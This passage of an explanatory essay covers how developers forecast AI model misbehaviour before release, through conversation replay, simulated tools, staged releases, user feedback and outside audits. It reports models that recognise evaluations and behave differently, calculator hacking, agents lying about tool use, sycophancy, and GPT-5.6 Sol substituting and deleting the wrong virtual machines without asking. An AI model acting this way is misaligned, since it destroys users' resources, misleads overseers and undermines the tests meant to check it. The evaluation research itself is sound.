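Williams and colleagues also compared the method with "Challenging Prompts", a test OpenAI already used, made up of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether harmful content would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases with large changes, against 7 of 13 for the older test. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism, where none of the models had given an unsafe answer to its prompts, so it could not detect any change. Much of the simulation's lead came from this one category, where the older test's prompts had become too easy. Without extremism,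 the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the older test in 7.

The team filed forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March, before its release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the revised forecasts were a fair test of the method. But they came too late to inform the release, and the March forecasts had not beaten either comparison by a statistically significant margin.

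Like the housing office, the researchers then looked for the cause of the errors. They had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its live answers had to come from the simulated environment. They also compared these replays with GPT-5.4's replays of GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolated the effect of using older recordings. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the cause was a mismatch between the software it used to generate answers and the software behind ChatGPT, and has since fixed that mismatch.

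An accurate forecast does not prove that the graders are right. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the predicted and observed rates will still agree. People have to read a sample of answers to find the errors the grader missed.

The search for unfamiliar misbehaviour has had one success, in hindsight. The audit would have revealed calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers calculated what an audit of 700,000 live conversations could establish, assuming that it detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 answers would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But a million replays have only about a 10% chance of containing even one case of a disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations,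 so developers still need testers who deliberately try to provoke such failures.

### When models recognise a test

Real conversations also make a test harder to recognise. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from real use or from an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of standard tests. The standard tests were often recognisable from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

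In this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue a conversation that another model began, and the comparison doesn't rule out that the new model could detect that the earlier answers are not in its own style.

An artificial test can make a model look too dangerous as well as too safe. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance. Telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. Perhaps an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence ignores a warning that it would heed in real use.

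Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent acts on files and networks that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has a second model imitate the tools. This model can consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. The researchers developed this method with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time when the imitating model worked without these resources.

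### The recorded user was talking to the old model

The main limit of replay is that it can't show how people would respond to the new model, because every recorded message is a reaction to the old one.

Suppose 100 people ask about a quarrel. The old model flatters 10 of them in its first answer, and the new model would flatter 30. Half of those flattered then ask for a message ending contact with the other person, so the recordings contain 5 such requests, while live use of the new model would produce 15. If the new model writes the message 60% of the time, replay predicts 3 harmful messages, but the true number is 9. The forecast would be too low by a factor of three even if every replayed answer were exactly what the new model would have written.

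Williams and colleagues found some evidence that this effect was modest in their data. Switching from GPT-5.2's recordings to GPT-5.4's changed the results much less than the faults in the environment did, and preliminary attempts to simulate several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But the two models are closely related, and the categories did not include sycophancy. The forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three. On the researchers' figures, that is more than older recordings alone could explain, so users' attachment to GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be the full explanation.

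The check after release covered only days 7 to 21 of GPT-5.4's use, so a feedback loop with users that takes months to develop would be missing from both the forecast and the outcome.

### Simulated users, staged releases and field studies

To learn how people react to a new model, a provider has to imitate them, expose some of them to it or study volunteers.

| Method | Cost | Realism | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
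| Replay | Computing and grading | Real messages, but no reaction to the new model | Loss of privacy |
| Simulated users | Computing, and building believable users | Reactions over many turns, but imitated ones | No exposure of real users |
| Small staged release | Low if monitoring already exists | Real reactions over days or weeks | Some users receive harmful answers |
| Field study | Recruitment, payment and months of work | Real reactions, including outside the chat | Volunteers may be affected for weeks |

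Simulated users can be misleading, which may be one reason OpenAI's simulated and live results on self-harm disagreed for GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider could test its simulated users on old conversations by hiding a person's next message and comparing it with the one the simulation writes. This would show whether the simulation can imitate reactions to the old model, which is a minimum requirement.

A staged release needs many users to detect a change in a rare behaviour. Suppose the rate of a harmful behaviour doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000 answers. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, the provider needs about 235,000 answers from each version. The new version would give about 47 harmful answers in that sample, roughly 24 more than the old one. That may be acceptable for needless requests for confirmation, but hardly for unsafe advice about suicide. The provider also has to grade the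 answers rather than rely on users' approval, which proved misleading in the GPT-4o test.

Of these methods, only field studies can follow people's friendships or confidence outside the chat, but they are slow. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment lasted three weeks. OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.1 conversations covers four weeks, and its GPT-5.2 sample starts two days later, so a study of one model could easily finish after its replacement arrives. It makes more sense to use field studies to learn which behaviours harm people, and then count those behaviours in faster tests of each version.

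### What a thumbs-up leaves out

A thumbs-up on the answer Dana received could mean that it was kind, quick or on her side. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* that binary votes don't reveal what influenced the voter. Working with eBay, they compared the feedback tools in 32 AI products and had 24 of the company's experts rate some of the tools. The tools were often hard to find, unclearly worded and designed with little attention to what users would gain by responding. The researchers then designed a prototype and tried it with 13 buyers and sellers.

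Earlier studies suggest that more detailed feedback helps. In one, combining several kinds of feedback, such as written comments and a choice of reasons for a failure, gave better training results than using one kind. In another, with 1,500 people from 75 countries, average scores hid the preferences of minority groups. Detail matters even more for testing than for training, because a developer can try to reproduce a specific complaint, such as "it agreed with me as soon as I objected", while a thumbs-down only shows where to start looking.

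Frik and colleagues describe user feedback as potentially more representative than the judgements of trained annotators. Whether it is depends on who responds. A provider could check this by asking randomly chosen users for feedback and comparing their answers with unprompted feedback, though some of those users will ignore the request.

Richer feedback also takes time to read. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and receives a written comment on one in a thousand. At a minute each, reading all 10,000 comments would take 167 hours, a full working day for about 21 people. Reading a random 300 would take five hours and be enough to estimate how common each complaint is, to within about 6 percentage points. A model could sort the rest. Written comments may also contain private details that a thumbs-up would not.

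A user's next message in a conversation is another source of feedback, and it takes no extra effort to give. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to look for signs of failure in users' replies. A reply such as "you never ran that search" would be a strong clue. A developer could then cut the conversation off just before the failure and give the earlier part to the next model as a test. Like complaints, this method catches only faults that users notice.

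### Incidents and outside audits as sources of tests

Incident reports can supply cases that random sampling would miss. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it tracks, investigates and discloses such cases, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. To turn a report into a test, a developer has to reconstruct the situation, decide what counts as failure and vary the details so that a model can't pass by memorising one answer.

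Tests built from failures can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose a model fails at random on 1% of its attempts at 10,000 prompts, and the developer saves the 100 prompts it failed on. If the same model tries those 100 again, it will fail on about one, so an unchanged model would appear to have corrected 99% of its mistakes. The developer can avoid this error by running both the old and new versions on the saved prompts several times.

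Outside auditors may think of failures that the developer's staff did not consider. Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating an audit as a continuing estimate of whether a system stays within a stated limit. Suppose the limit is 10 harmful answers per 100,000, and an auditor finds 9 in a sample of 50,000. A system at the limit would produce 5 on average, and 9 or more about 7% of the time, so the result justifies collecting more data but does not yet prove a violation. The developer could apply the same limit and the same grader to replays before the next release.

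Most auditors have no recent conversations to replay. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether auditors could instead use WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had OpenAI's models continue about 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the resulting failure rates were within a factor of about three of the rates in live use, but the errors were much larger for failures related to agents' work, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. An auditor could still use the data to compare ordinary chat models from different companies.

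*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The review was due to start in early December 2026. Transluce's staff can examine selected tests, many past transcripts and the models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant further access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. Because the review covers the tests themselves, it could find gaps that a comparison of forecasts with outcomes would miss, such as a category that nobody is grading.

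### What developers have changed so far

Weidinger and colleagues' argument and NIST's report make recommendations, but they don't show that developers follow them. There is some evidence that OpenAI does. The company wrote in June 2026 that simulated deployments had already informed its safety measures and release decisions. Its July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes problems found by simulating employees' use of the model. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines, but GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them and substituted three others without asking. Hsu and Arnesen wrote in November that OpenAI was starting to track the gap between tests and real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, lists deployment simulation among its current methods.

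This is good evidence that OpenAI has changed how it tests models, but weaker evidence that the tests affect what it releases. The June summary gives no example of a release that the company delayed or altered because of a simulation. All of this evidence also comes from one company's own staff, so it does not show what other developers do. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing forecasts and their later outcomes in system cards. If OpenAI published each forecast before releasing the model, outsiders could check whether its forecasts were improving and whether it had released a model despite forecasting more harm.
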